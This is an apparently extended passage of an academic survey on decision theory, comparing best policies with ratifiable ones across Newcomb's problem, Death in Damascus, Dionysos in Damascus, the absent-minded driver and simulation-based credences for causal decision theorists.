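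A best policy must be ratifiable if the predictor draws its prediction from the agent's own policy and the payoff stays the same when the act and the prediction are swapped. Moving a small probability ε from act c to act a changes V in two ways. The agent takes a more often, which changes V by ε(q(a) − q(c)), and the predictor predicts a more often, which by symmetry changes V by the same amount. The remaining term, in ε², is negligible when ε is small. If a policy uses c although a has a higher act value, this move improves it, so it was not a best policy.

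Death in Damascus and the coordination game have this symmetry, but Newcomb's problem lacks it. An agent that takes both boxes when the predictor expects one-boxing gets 15, and one that takes only the opaque box when the predictor expects two-boxing gets nothing.

When the payoffs are slightly asymmetric, the ratifiable policy differs slightly from the best one. Harper scores death as −100 and survival as 0, and adds 5 for staying in Damascus, where the man could visit his mother. If Death goes to Damascus with the same probability that the man stays there, the ratifiable probability of staying is 0.525, while the best is 0.5125.

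Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should care about ratifiability. Harper holds that a rational agent must choose a ratifiable option whenever there is one, while Rabinowicz argues that an option's stability gives the agent no reason for or against choosing it.

### Nash equilibrium and maximin play

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, π is ratifiable if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use π. This is because q_π(a) is then the payoff of playing a against an opponent who plays π. The three ratifiable policies in the coordination game are its three Nash equilibria.

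Players who must share a policy cannot reach equilibria in which their policies differ. Harper considers a game by Reed Richter in which two partners each get 10 if both choose the first option, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose the second. In two of the game's equilibria, the partners choose differently and get 100 each. If they must share a policy, their only ratifiable one is to choose the first option with probability of about 0.924, which gives each an expected payoff of about 16.8. Because the payoffs are symmetric, this is also their best shared policy. Always choosing the first option would give each only 10.

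Suppose that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the opponent sees π and responds with whatever is worst for the agent, possibly mixing responses that are equally bad. According to Bell and colleagues, π can then be ratifiable only if it is a maximin policy, meaning one whose worst-case payoff is as high as possible. If π is ratifiable, no act does better than V(π) against the opponent's response, so the opponent could hold every policy to V(π) or less by sticking to that response. No policy can therefore guarantee more than V(π), and π guarantees V(π) because the opponent is already doing its worst.

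The converse can fail because the opponent is often indifferent between several responses to the maximin policy, and whether the policy is ratifiable depends on which one it chooses. In Harper's game with the visit to the mother, the maximin policy is to stay with probability 1/2, which guarantees −47.5. This policy is ratifiable if Death responds by going to Damascus with probability 0.525, because the man is then indifferent between staying and fleeing. If Death instead always goes to Damascus, the man would rather flee, so the policy is not ratifiable.

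*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) connects causal decision theory to Nash equilibrium for agents that are computer programs. Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation would run for ever, so the paper gives them an oracle. This idealised device reports whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above or below some number, and may answer at random when the probability is exactly that number. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by giving each answer half the time, the same even mixture as in Death in Damascus. If several programs use such an oracle to choose the acts with the best causal consequences, they play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game arises from some such oracle.

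Skyrms instead reaches equilibrium from the agent's knowledge of itself. Suppose an agent is about to receive some information, knows that it will then take the act with the highest expected payoff, and knows which act that will be for each thing it might learn. Then it knows, before the information arrives, that it will take a ratifiable act. To see why, suppose several findings would lead it to take act A. Learning only that it will take A amounts to learning that one of these findings is true. Since A has the highest expected payoff given each finding, it also has the highest expected payoff given that one of them is true.

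The game theorist Robert Aumann had used reasoning of this kind in 1987 for players who each receive private information before a game. If it is common knowledge that all the players maximise expected payoff in this way, none of them would want to change their act after learning only that they were going to take it. When the players also start from the same probabilities, the result is a correlated equilibrium, in which their acts may depend on related pieces of information. If the players already know what they are going to do, it is a Nash equilibrium.

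## Should a rational agent choose the best policy or a ratifiable one?

In Newcomb's problem the best policy is to one-box and the only ratifiable policy is to two-box, so no policy is both. Defenders of one-boxing mostly point out that agents with that policy receive more money, while defenders of two-boxing point out that the money is already either in the box or not when the agent chooses.

### The case for the best policy

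One-boxers end up richer, so their defenders ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich.

Evidential decision theorists face the same awkward question in a transparent version of the problem, discussed in *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), where the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. An agent who can see the million learns nothing more about the box by leaving the $1,000 behind, so EDT and CDT both favour taking everything. Followers of either theory therefore tend to find the million missing, while someone whose policy is to leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million would tend to find it there.

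*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rule designed to avoid such losses. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result. Anything else that computes the same function, or models it accurately, should give a matching output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, unless one is faulty. An FDT agent therefore never imagines one-boxing while a competent predictor expects two-boxing. It reasons that the box is probably full if it one-boxes and probably empty if it two-boxes, so it one-boxes.

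Yudkowsky and Soares separate FDT from EDT with the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent following EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent following FDT smokes because the lesion does not model anybody's decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to one-box, offered before the predictor makes its prediction, and one not to smoke, offered before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first and refuse the second. This shows a difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, but a two-boxer can accept it, because wishing that one had made a commitment is not obviously a reason to act as though one had.

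Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gives similar advice while keeping CDT's view that only causal dependence matters. Barnett's agent evaluates policies instead of single acts, so it takes into account predictors and simulations that respond to its policy. Barnett is thinking particularly of computer programs, which may have copies and whose source code other people may be able to read. But the agent must sometimes ignore what it has observed. For instance, the borrower who already has the money must choose as though the lender had not yet decided. Barnett considers this an advantage for an agent that needs others to trust its assurances.

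### The case for ratifiability

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives two arguments for two-boxing. The first is that the agent's act does not affect what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in there. The second, which goes back to Nozick, is that the agent would take both boxes if it knew what was in the opaque box, whether it was full or empty. The agent can therefore already tell what a better-informed version of itself would choose, and should defer to that version.

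A one-boxer can answer that agents who would two-box once they knew what was in the box are the ones who find it empty, as the transparent version shows. But this again concerns what sort of agent it is better to be, and a person already standing in front of the boxes cannot change what is in them.

The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the principle behind two-boxing in general form: one should not choose an act if one knows that it would leave one worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ratifiability applies much the same idea to an agent that knows its own policy. It is more demanding than the first of Kment's arguments, because the alternative need not be better in every case. It only has to have a higher expected payoff given what the agent's own policy reveals about the prediction. (The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues, as the same post recounts,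 that whatever supports the principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, where CDT seems to violate it.)

Neal defends two-boxing by asking how a real predictor might work. It could use a participant's age, school grades and place of birth, and still be right often enough for EDT to favour one-boxing. Neal thinks the participant should clearly take both boxes in that case. Near-perfect prediction, on Neal's view, would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and CDT would then favour one-boxing because participants could not rule out being the simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares might agree with Neal about the predictor that uses background facts, since it looks more like the lesion than like a second calculator. If so, part of the dispute is about what the predictor responds to, and the two sides disagree only about predictors that track the agent's reasoning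 or policy.

### Current beliefs or a stable point

A CDT agent evaluates acts using its beliefs about the prediction, and those beliefs change as it notices which act it is leaning toward. Causal decision theorists disagree about which of these beliefs the agent should use.

In Andy Egan's example, Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will go through with it, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. If h is her probability that a shot would hit, the expected payoff of shooting is 20h − 10. If h starts at 0.8, for example, the expected payoff is 6. Once she finds herself about to shoot, she suspects that she has the lesion, and if h falls to 0.2, the expected payoff falls to −6.

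Egan concludes that CDT endorses an irrational act. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, replies that Egan applies an endorsement based on Mary's initial beliefs to a decision she makes after those beliefs have changed. Armendt holds that an agent should always judge its acts by its current beliefs. On this view, Mary should shoot if she stops deliberating at the start, but not if she stops one step later.

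James Joyce thinks Mary is not yet in a good position to choose at either moment. In his view, an agent must use any relevant information it can get without giving anything up, and Mary's deliberation keeps supplying some until she reaches a stable point, where h is 1/2 and both acts are worth 0. She may then pick either. Frank Arntzenius goes further and requires a fully rational person to be at the stable point throughout.

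Armendt thinks this makes little practical difference. Anyone who can see that their deliberation is heading for a tie can "just pick", without working out exactly where the tie lies, which may be difficult if the payoffs are lopsided. The views differ when thinking takes significant time or effort, or when something interrupts it. Armendt would then let Mary act on the beliefs she has, while Joyce's argument no longer applies because the information is no longer free.

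Joyce's stable point is closely related to a ratifiable mixed policy, since every act still under consideration has the highest act value. But the act Mary finally picks need not be ratifiable. If she picks shooting, learning that she will shoot gives her a reason not to. Joyce and Armendt tolerate such foreseeable regret, whereas Arntzenius counts it against an act. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, objects to judging by current beliefs for a related reason. Mary could have worked out from the start what choosing to shoot would tell her, so she should take that into account before she chooses.

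A different sort of problem, in which agents may look at free evidence before they bet, provides an argument for banning unratifiable acts outright, a view that Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, calls principled ratificationism. Looking can itself carry information, for example if a psychologist has predicted whether the agent will look and has arranged a hidden coin accordingly. An agent following CDT evaluates looking with the beliefs it has before deciding to look, but will bet with the beliefs it has afterwards, and this mismatch can make free evidence seem harmful. If the agent instead evaluates looking on the supposition that it will look, the mismatch disappears, and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under plausible assumptions, looking is always ratifiable. However, this result covers only the choice between looking and not looking, and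 the ban forbids every act in problems where none is ratifiable.

### A ratifiable act that looks terrible

Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, tests ratifiability with a case called "Dionysos in Damascus". The agent can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which it will choose. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting there to engage the agent in a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. Whatever Dionysos predicted, another god is in Homs and will savagely torture the agent if it goes there.

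| | Dionysos predicted Aleppo | Dionysos predicted Damascus | Dionysos predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Suppose for simplicity that Dionysos is never wrong. An agent that goes to Aleppo gets −1 and would have got 0 in Damascus, so going to Aleppo is not ratifiable. Going to Damascus is not ratifiable for the same reason. An agent that goes to Homs gets −20 and would have got −25 anywhere else. Going to Homs is therefore the only ratifiable act, although the agent gets 19 less than it would by choosing either of the others.

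Tossing a coin between Aleppo and Damascus does not help, because Dionysos also foresees how the coin will land. The example depends on this assumption, because an even mixture of the two cities would be ratifiable if he could foresee only the probabilities. Either city would then have an expected payoff of −0.5, compared with −10 for Homs.

Schwarz, who favours two-boxing, suggests that one could defend going to Homs in the same way. The agent admits that going to Aleppo would be better news, but its aim is not to produce good news. Dionysos has predicted that it is rational, so the gas is ready, and it can now only choose between torture and death. It wishes he had thought it irrational, because he would then have given it better options.

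Schwarz also gives an argument for overriding ratifiability here. The only objection to Aleppo is that Damascus would have been slightly better, and the agent can see that if it chose Damascus, Aleppo would have been slightly better. Neither objection seems a good reason to be tortured. One way to make this precise is to evaluate groups of acts as well as single acts. Given that the agent will be in either Aleppo or Damascus, Homs would be much worse, so the pair is ratifiable even though neither member is. The agent could then rule out Homs and decide between Aleppo and Damascus. One-boxing does not become ratifiable in this way, since two-boxing pays more given that the agent one-boxes.

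Schwarz does not settle on either answer. The second is attractive, but an agent that accepts it will go to Aleppo knowing that Damascus is better, which violates the principle that supported two-boxing. Anyone who allows this exception needs to explain why a sure loss of 1 is acceptable here but a sure loss of $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is not.

### Choosing by the difference an act makes

Gallow offers an explanation that does not rely on ratifiability. Let q_a(b) be the value of act b, given that the agent's policy is to take act a for certain. The difference that a makes compared with b is then

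I(a, b) = q_a(a) − q_a(b).

I(a, b) is how much better than b the agent would expect a to be, once it had chosen a. Between two acts, Gallow recommends a if I(a, b) is greater than I(b, a), whereas a is ratifiable if I(a, b) is at least 0 for every alternative b. EDT compares q_a(a) with q_b(b), so it also counts good or bad news about things the agent cannot affect.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always makes a difference of +$1,000 and one-boxing a difference of −$1,000, so Gallow recommends two-boxing. The rule can also decide between two unratifiable acts. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death correctly predicts 90% of those who stay in Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Someone who goes to Aleppo expects 4 and would have expected 6 in Damascus, a difference of −2. Someone who stays expects 1 and would have expected 9 in Aleppo, a difference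 of −8. Gallow therefore recommends Aleppo.

Comparing more than two acts in pairs can produce a cycle. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent has reasons to prefer box P to box Q (strength 115), Q to R (strength 80), and R to P (strength 15), where strength is the gap between the two differences. Gallow's agent considers the reasons from strongest to weakest and drops any that would complete a cycle, so here it drops the reason to prefer R to P and takes P.

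In Dionysos, an agent that goes to Aleppo gets −1 instead of the −10 it would have got in Homs, a difference of 9. An agent that goes to Homs gets −20 instead of the −25 it would have got in Aleppo, a difference of 5. Damascus compares with Homs in the same way, and Aleppo and Damascus tie, so Gallow recommends either of them.

If the two payoffs of −25 become −30, going to Homs makes a difference of 10, which is more than 9, so Gallow recommends Homs. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow accepts this reversal. Going to Homs indicates that the world is in a terrible state, but it also indicates that the agent is improving the world by more than the other option would indicate.

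Someone who cares about policy values will find this hard to accept, because agents that go to Homs still get −20 and agents that go to Aleppo still get −1. The only payoff that changed is for an outcome that never occurs if Dionysos is always right. Homs was also the only ratifiable act before the change, and it still is. So Gallow's rule selects Aleppo in the first version, though it isn't ratifiable, and Homs in the second, though it isn't the best policy.

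The rule can even favour an act that is worse than an alternative whatever the predictor has done. In an example Gallow takes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent points to one of two boxes and receives what is inside. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the agent not to point to. Pointing with the right hand costs a small fee, so pointing to the same box with the left hand is always better, whatever she has predicted. But she always predicts correctly for agents who use their left hand, and only half the time for those who use their right. Left-handed pointers therefore get nothing, while right-handed pointers average $50 minus the fee. Gallow recommends the right hand, because anyone who points with the left can be sure that the other box holds the $100. Gallow agrees here with those who judge by results, and so cannot defend two-boxing merely by saying that an agent should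 never take an act that is worse in every case.

### When several policies are ratifiable

Principled ratificationism forbids unratifiable acts but does not specify how to choose among ratifiable ones. In another of Gallow's examples, "Cake in Damascus", a fairy godmother has left a cake worth 10 in the city where she predicted the agent would go. She is right about 90% of those who go to Damascus and 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Always going to Damascus is worth 9, always going to Aleppo is worth 6, and both are ratifiable.

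One could accept either. On Armendt's view, the agent should go to Aleppo if it is currently more than 80% confident that it will go there, and otherwise to Damascus. Gallow finds this odd, because the agent can become more confident that it will go to Damascus just by forming the intention to go there, which then makes Damascus the right choice.

*Back to ratificationism?* considers the alternative of choosing the ratifiable option with the highest expected payoff given that it is chosen. This rule selects Damascus. An agent that adjusts its beliefs gradually, as in Skyrms's account of deliberation, may instead settle on the ratifiable option nearest to where it started. An agent that jumps straight to the best ratifiable option will generally do better, but the post acknowledges that nothing the agent has learned seems to justify the jump.

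A causal decision theorist has a further reason to hesitate over this rule. It ranks Damascus above Aleppo because 9 is more than 6, but the two values assume different predictions. An agent that has settled on Aleppo would expect only 4 from switching to Damascus. Evidential decision theorists one-box because they compare values across predictions, and this rule allows the same kind of comparison among ratifiable options.

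The best ratifiable policy can still be far worse than the best policy. In an example from the same post, an agent may open a black box, a white box or neither. Opening neither pays one cent. If the predictor expected the agent to open the black box, she put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black one. If she expected the agent to open the white box, she put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white one. If she expected the agent to open neither, she left both empty.

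Opening neither box is ratifiable but worth only a cent. If the predictor expects each act with the probability the agent gives it, it is also ratifiable to open the white box with probability of about 0.999 and the black box otherwise, which is worth about $999. Opening each box half the time is worth about $250,000, but it is not ratifiable. Under that policy, the white box has an expected payoff of about $500,000 and the black box about $500, so an agent who expects to follow it would prefer to open the white box.

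### Scoring decision theories by results

Writers on both sides often claim that one theory outperforms another. Sjölander complains that they rarely define good performance, and cites philosophers who just declare that their preferred theory gets Newcomb's problem right. Sjölander measures a theory by the average payoff in a population made to follow it. This measure separates the facts about the population from each agent's beliefs about them, so a theory's score depends on what actually happens to its followers. Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which agents maximise their estimate of what they personally would receive if an intervention set their act. Under certain assumptions, this theory achieves the best possible score.

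Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacists testing a drug, who vary one thing and observe the effect on another. Greene argues that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem vary different things. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the box fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If the experimenter varies the decision theory, followers of a one-boxing theory tend to get $1,000,000 and followers of a two-boxing theory $1,000. In the terms used here, the first experiment compares act values under a fixed policy, and the second compares policy values. Both are causal experiments, so a person can one-box without adopting EDT.

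An agent may also do badly because of false beliefs rather than its decision theory. Greene therefore runs the thought experiment in a situation where the agent's beliefs are accurate, and measures success there.

Greene sides with those who test theories, as did David Gauthier, who held that a disposition to choose is rational if no other disposition would lead to choices with a higher expected payoff. Christopher Meacham makes the weaker claim that a theory has something in its favour if its followers generally end up richer. A two-boxer can accept all of Greene's results and still deny that the second experiment bears on what to do in front of the boxes, where the agent can vary only the act.

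Joyce replies to the argument from riches that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that somebody could invent a problem to favour any theory, however bad. For example, a predictor might reward only agents who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they think dismissing Newcomb's problem on these grounds begs the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational. They propose excluding problems where the payoff depends on how agents reach a decision, and allowing those where it depends on what others predict agents will do. Bell and colleagues' problems satisfy this condition, because the payoffs depend only on the probabilities of the agent's acts, so two agents with the same policy do equally well however they reached it.

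## Can the best policy be justified one act at a time?

An agent that wants to follow the best policy in Newcomb's problem still has to choose an act. If it compares the two acts while holding its policy fixed, two-boxing is worth more. This comparison leaves out the policy's effect on the payoffs, which the derivative of V includes.

Suppose the agent multiplies all its probabilities by 1 − ε, for some small ε, and adds ε to the probability of act a. V changes for two reasons: the agent takes a more often, and whatever depends on its policy responds. If the act values vary smoothly with the policy, V changes at the rate

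q_π(a) − V(π) + the sum, over all acts b, of π(b) × (the rate at which q_π(b) changes).

Call q_π(a) − V(π) the direct gain and the sum the policy effect. A policy is ratifiable, in the sense of surviving the agent's knowledge that it will follow it, if the direct gain is at most zero for every act. A best policy needs the total to be at most zero for every act, since otherwise a small shift would improve it. Call this requirement the slope test. In Newcomb's problem, with 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, the figures are:

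| | Direct gain | Policy effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From certain one-boxing towards two-boxing | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| From certain two-boxing towards one-boxing | −5 | +10 | +5 |

One-boxing passes the slope test and two-boxing fails it, although the direct gain favours two-boxing in both rows.

The decomposition also shows why the best policy is not ratifiable in the inspector problem. At that policy, taking the first act more often produces a direct gain of 0.495, which the resulting larger fine exactly cancels.

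To justify the best policy one act at a time, an agent would need a way to include its policy's effect on payoffs when it compares acts. The main proposal is that the agent should be unsure which of several decisions it is making.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver passes two motorway exits that look alike, and at the second he does not remember having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. He cannot plan to continue once and then leave, because he cannot tell which exit he has reached. If he continues with probability p each time,

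V = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best policy is to continue with probability p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always leaving. Even without a predictor, the payoff of continuing at the first exit depends on the policy, because the same policy governs the second exit.

Under his policy, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. Suppose that when he reaches an exit, he divides his credence about which one it is in the same proportion, giving 3/5 to the first and 2/5 to the second. He then asks what a single act would cause, assuming that he follows his policy at the other exit.

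- Leaving pays 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected payoff is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing at the first exit leads to the second, where his policy is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing at the second pays 1. The expected payoff is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. If he instead had a credence of 1/2 in being at each exit, the acts would be equally good at p = 1/3, a policy worth only 1.

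Generalised thirding is the rule of dividing credence in proportion to how often the agent expects to be in each position. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets each waking. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a credence of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only a third of the expected wakings follow heads.

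Piccione and Rubinstein proved that under generalised thirding every best policy is causally ratifiable if everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues restate this result and a sharper one by Oesterheld and Conitzer, that the policies ratifiable under these credences are exactly those that pass the slope test. This follows from the product rule of calculus. The expected payoff contains products such as p × p, one factor for each visit. To differentiate such a product, one changes each factor in turn while holding the others fixed, then adds up the results. An agent following CDT also changes one visit at a time, and generalised thirding gives each visit the right weight in the sum. In the driver's case, continuing is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving, which is the slope of V divided by the expected number of visits.

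### Passing the test with a bad policy

The slope test considers only small changes, so a policy can pass it and still be far from best. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. Then

V = 1 − p + 2p².

Always continuing is the best policy and is worth 2. But a driver whose policy is always to leave is sure he is at the first exit, and expects that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get nothing. So he leaves and gets 1. Always leaving also passes the slope test, since V falls as p rises from 0.

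The policy p = 1/4, where continuing and leaving both have an expected payoff of 0.8, also passes the test. Its value is 0.875, the lowest of any policy. It passes, as a best policy would, because the slope of a curve is zero at the bottom as well as at the top.

EDT can avoid this trap. An evidential driver treats his choice as settling what he does at both exits. If he uses generalised thirding, he counts a route through both exits twice, and with the original payoffs he would continue with a probability of about 0.53 instead of 2/3. He should use generalised double-halfing, which leaves the probability of each complete route unchanged and divides it among the exits along the route. The value he assigns to each policy then equals V, so he picks the best one.

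This advantage depends on the agent facing the same situation more than once. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that where this never happens, CDT with generalised thirding and EDT with generalised double-halfing accept the same policies. For example, suppose an agent visits a red room and then a blue one, and forgets in the second what it did in the first. Its payoff is 2 for choosing left in both rooms, 1 for choosing right in both and 0 otherwise. If its policy is to choose right in both, switching in only one room would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0, so both theories accept this inferior policy.

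### Thinking one might be the predictor's simulation

In Newcomb's problem the agent acts only once, but if the predictor simulates the agent, the simulated agent also makes a choice, and the real one cannot easily tell that it is not the simulation. If it gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, one-boxing has a 1/2 chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and a 1/2 chance of giving up $1,000. CDT then favours one-boxing by $499,500. Neal used a similar argument to reconcile CDT with one-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends.

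The credences matter more when the predictor is less accurate. In one of their examples, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The prediction is right 75% of the time. A generalised thirder has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, while a halfer has a credence of 1/4. Both would one-box if the full box held $1,000,000. Suppose it holds only $2,500. One-boxing is still the best policy, since it averages $1,875 compared with $1,625 for two-boxing. The thirder expects to gain about $167 by one-boxing and does so, but the halfer expects to lose $125 and two-boxes.

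The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. It also needs a reason for the agent to doubt that it is real when nobody has literally simulated it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves, so an agent could identify with an accurate prediction of itself. This is harder to accept if the prediction came from a DNA sample. The agent may also need to identify with things whose experiences differ from its own. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, and each is sure from her shoes which twin she is, CDT again recommends defection.

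### Dorothea and Theodora

Dorothea's problem is a harder test, because Theodora is not an exact copy of her. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each of her two awakenings with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Cooper and colleagues show that Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6.

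Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were seven of her, six in Theodora's simulations and one real. Under generalised thirding, her credence that she is a simulation is 6/7. She then compares cooperating with defecting.

1. If she is a simulation, her act matters only if the other two simulations on that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates from 1/6 to 5/6.
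2. This helps the real Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on her other awakening, which has probability F(p). In that case it is worth 3. The expected gain from cooperating as a simulation is therefore 4p(1 − p)F(p).
3. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2.

The overall advantage of cooperating is

6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

This is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. At p = 0 and p = 1 the simulations never disagree, so only the cost remains. Always defecting therefore also passes, and always cooperating fails.

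| Probability of cooperating | Policy value | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 (the worst policy) | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 (the best policy) | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

So Dorothea can follow her best policy without wanting to depart from it, even though the real Dorothea always gets 2 more by defecting. But her reasoning would also allow her to follow the worst policy. Comparing a policy with those close to it could rule out 0.36, because V rises on either side of it. This check would not rule out always defecting, which is better than every policy close to it.

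### What the simulation story requires

An exact simulation model is available only for some dependence functions. Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependant can base its behaviour on N independent samples of the agent's acts if and only if F is a polynomial of degree at most N that can be written with non-negative coefficients. With two acts, this means writing F in powers of p and 1 − p. Theodora's function qualifies, since it equals

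(1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³.

The function 4p(1 − p) is a polynomial but does not qualify. A dependant with this function never cooperates if the agent always defects, so it must defect whenever all its samples are defections. If the agent cooperates half the time, all N samples are defections with probability 1/2^N, so the dependant would sometimes defect. But the function equals 1 at p = 1/2, which requires the dependant to always cooperate.

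If one model of this kind exists, infinitely many do, because a dependant could always run one more simulation and ignore its result. The extra simulations change the agent's credence that it is a simulation, but they don't change which policies pass.

Cooper and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler idea that the agent should imagine being a predictor that reads its whole policy, instead of one that samples its acts. In their example, the best policy usually declines to buy either of two boxes and, when it does buy, favours one of them. This policy is ratifiable under the sampling model but not under the policy-reading model, because an agent that imagined reading its whole policy would want to switch to the less favoured box.

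Dependence functions that are not polynomials can be approximated. In a second version of the twins' story, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on each awakening with a probability equal to the square root of Dorothea's. The policy value is V = 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea should aim to cooperate for certain. No finite number of samples reproduces a square root exactly, but Theodora could sample Dorothea many times and apply F to the observed frequency of cooperation. With enough samples, aiming to cooperate for certain is the only policy that passes.

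Approximations of this kind exist whenever F is continuous. For any sequence of approximations that converges to the true function, some sequence of passing policies converges to the set of best policies. But other passing policies can converge to bad ones. An approximation can stay close to the true function while having many tiny ripples, and a policy at the top or bottom of a ripple may pass. In a simple example, Cooper and colleagues can choose the ripples so that a sequence of passing policies converges to any policy they like. A best policy differs from the others in that some passing policies approach it whichever sequence of approximations is used.

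A third approach, which requires F to be differentiable, uses a model that is accurate only for small changes around the policy the agent expects to follow. If Dorothea expects to cooperate with probability 1, she can suppose that Theodora samples her once per awakening and cooperates with probability about 0.95 after seeing cooperation and 0.53 after seeing defection. These probabilities match the value and slope of the square-root function at p = 1. Dorothea's credence is 2/3 that she is a simulation and 1/3 that she is the real Dorothea. Cooperating gains 1.2 in the first case and loses 1.6 in the second, for an expected gain of about 0.27.

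This local version always accepts the best policies, but it loses much of the original motivation. Dorothea has no independent reason to believe that Theodora samples her once, and she would imagine a different procedure if she expected to follow another policy. Cooper and colleagues answer that CDT depends only on what would happen if one act were different, so the model need not be right about distant policies. They also offer a version that drops the simulations and weights each dependant by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. In the square-root case, one permissible set of weights gives Dorothea a credence of 1/6 in being herself, instead of 1/3, but both sets lead to the same policies. These numbers are hard to see as ordinary beliefs about who one is, since the facts do not settle them and the choice between them does not affect what Dorothea does.

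### Jumps and shared randomness

Without continuity, even this much freedom in choosing credences is not enough. Cooper and colleagues prove this with the demon that poisons a bottle of wine if the agent would drink it with any positive probability. The best policy is never to drink. An agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is not poisoned. Drinking would gain it 1 if it is the real agent, and would make no difference if it is inside the demon's prediction, because the real agent will not drink anyway. Any positive credence in being the real agent therefore gives drinking the higher expected payoff.

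The proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and must think that its act affects what that copy does. Second, it must give no credence to situations that cannot arise under its policy. Without the second condition, the agent could imagine that the wine was already poisoned.

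V has no jump here, but the act value of drinking does, so the division into a direct gain and a policy effect fails. At the policy of never drinking, drinking more often lowers V steeply, even though drinking has the higher act value.

Small jumps in a dependant's behaviour also cause problems. Suppose a dependant copies the agent but first rounds p down to the nearest hundredth. Its behaviour is always within a hundredth of the agent's, but most small changes in p don't affect it. Cooper and colleagues show that a theory that accepts the best policy whatever the payoffs must treat the agent's acts as making no difference to such a dependant whenever the agent's policy is mixed. The theory then accepts every mixed policy.

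The other essential assumption is that copies randomise independently. In the paper's example, an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent once and puts $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and its simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to take each box half the time, which yields an expected $0.50, and CDT with generalised thirding permits only this policy.

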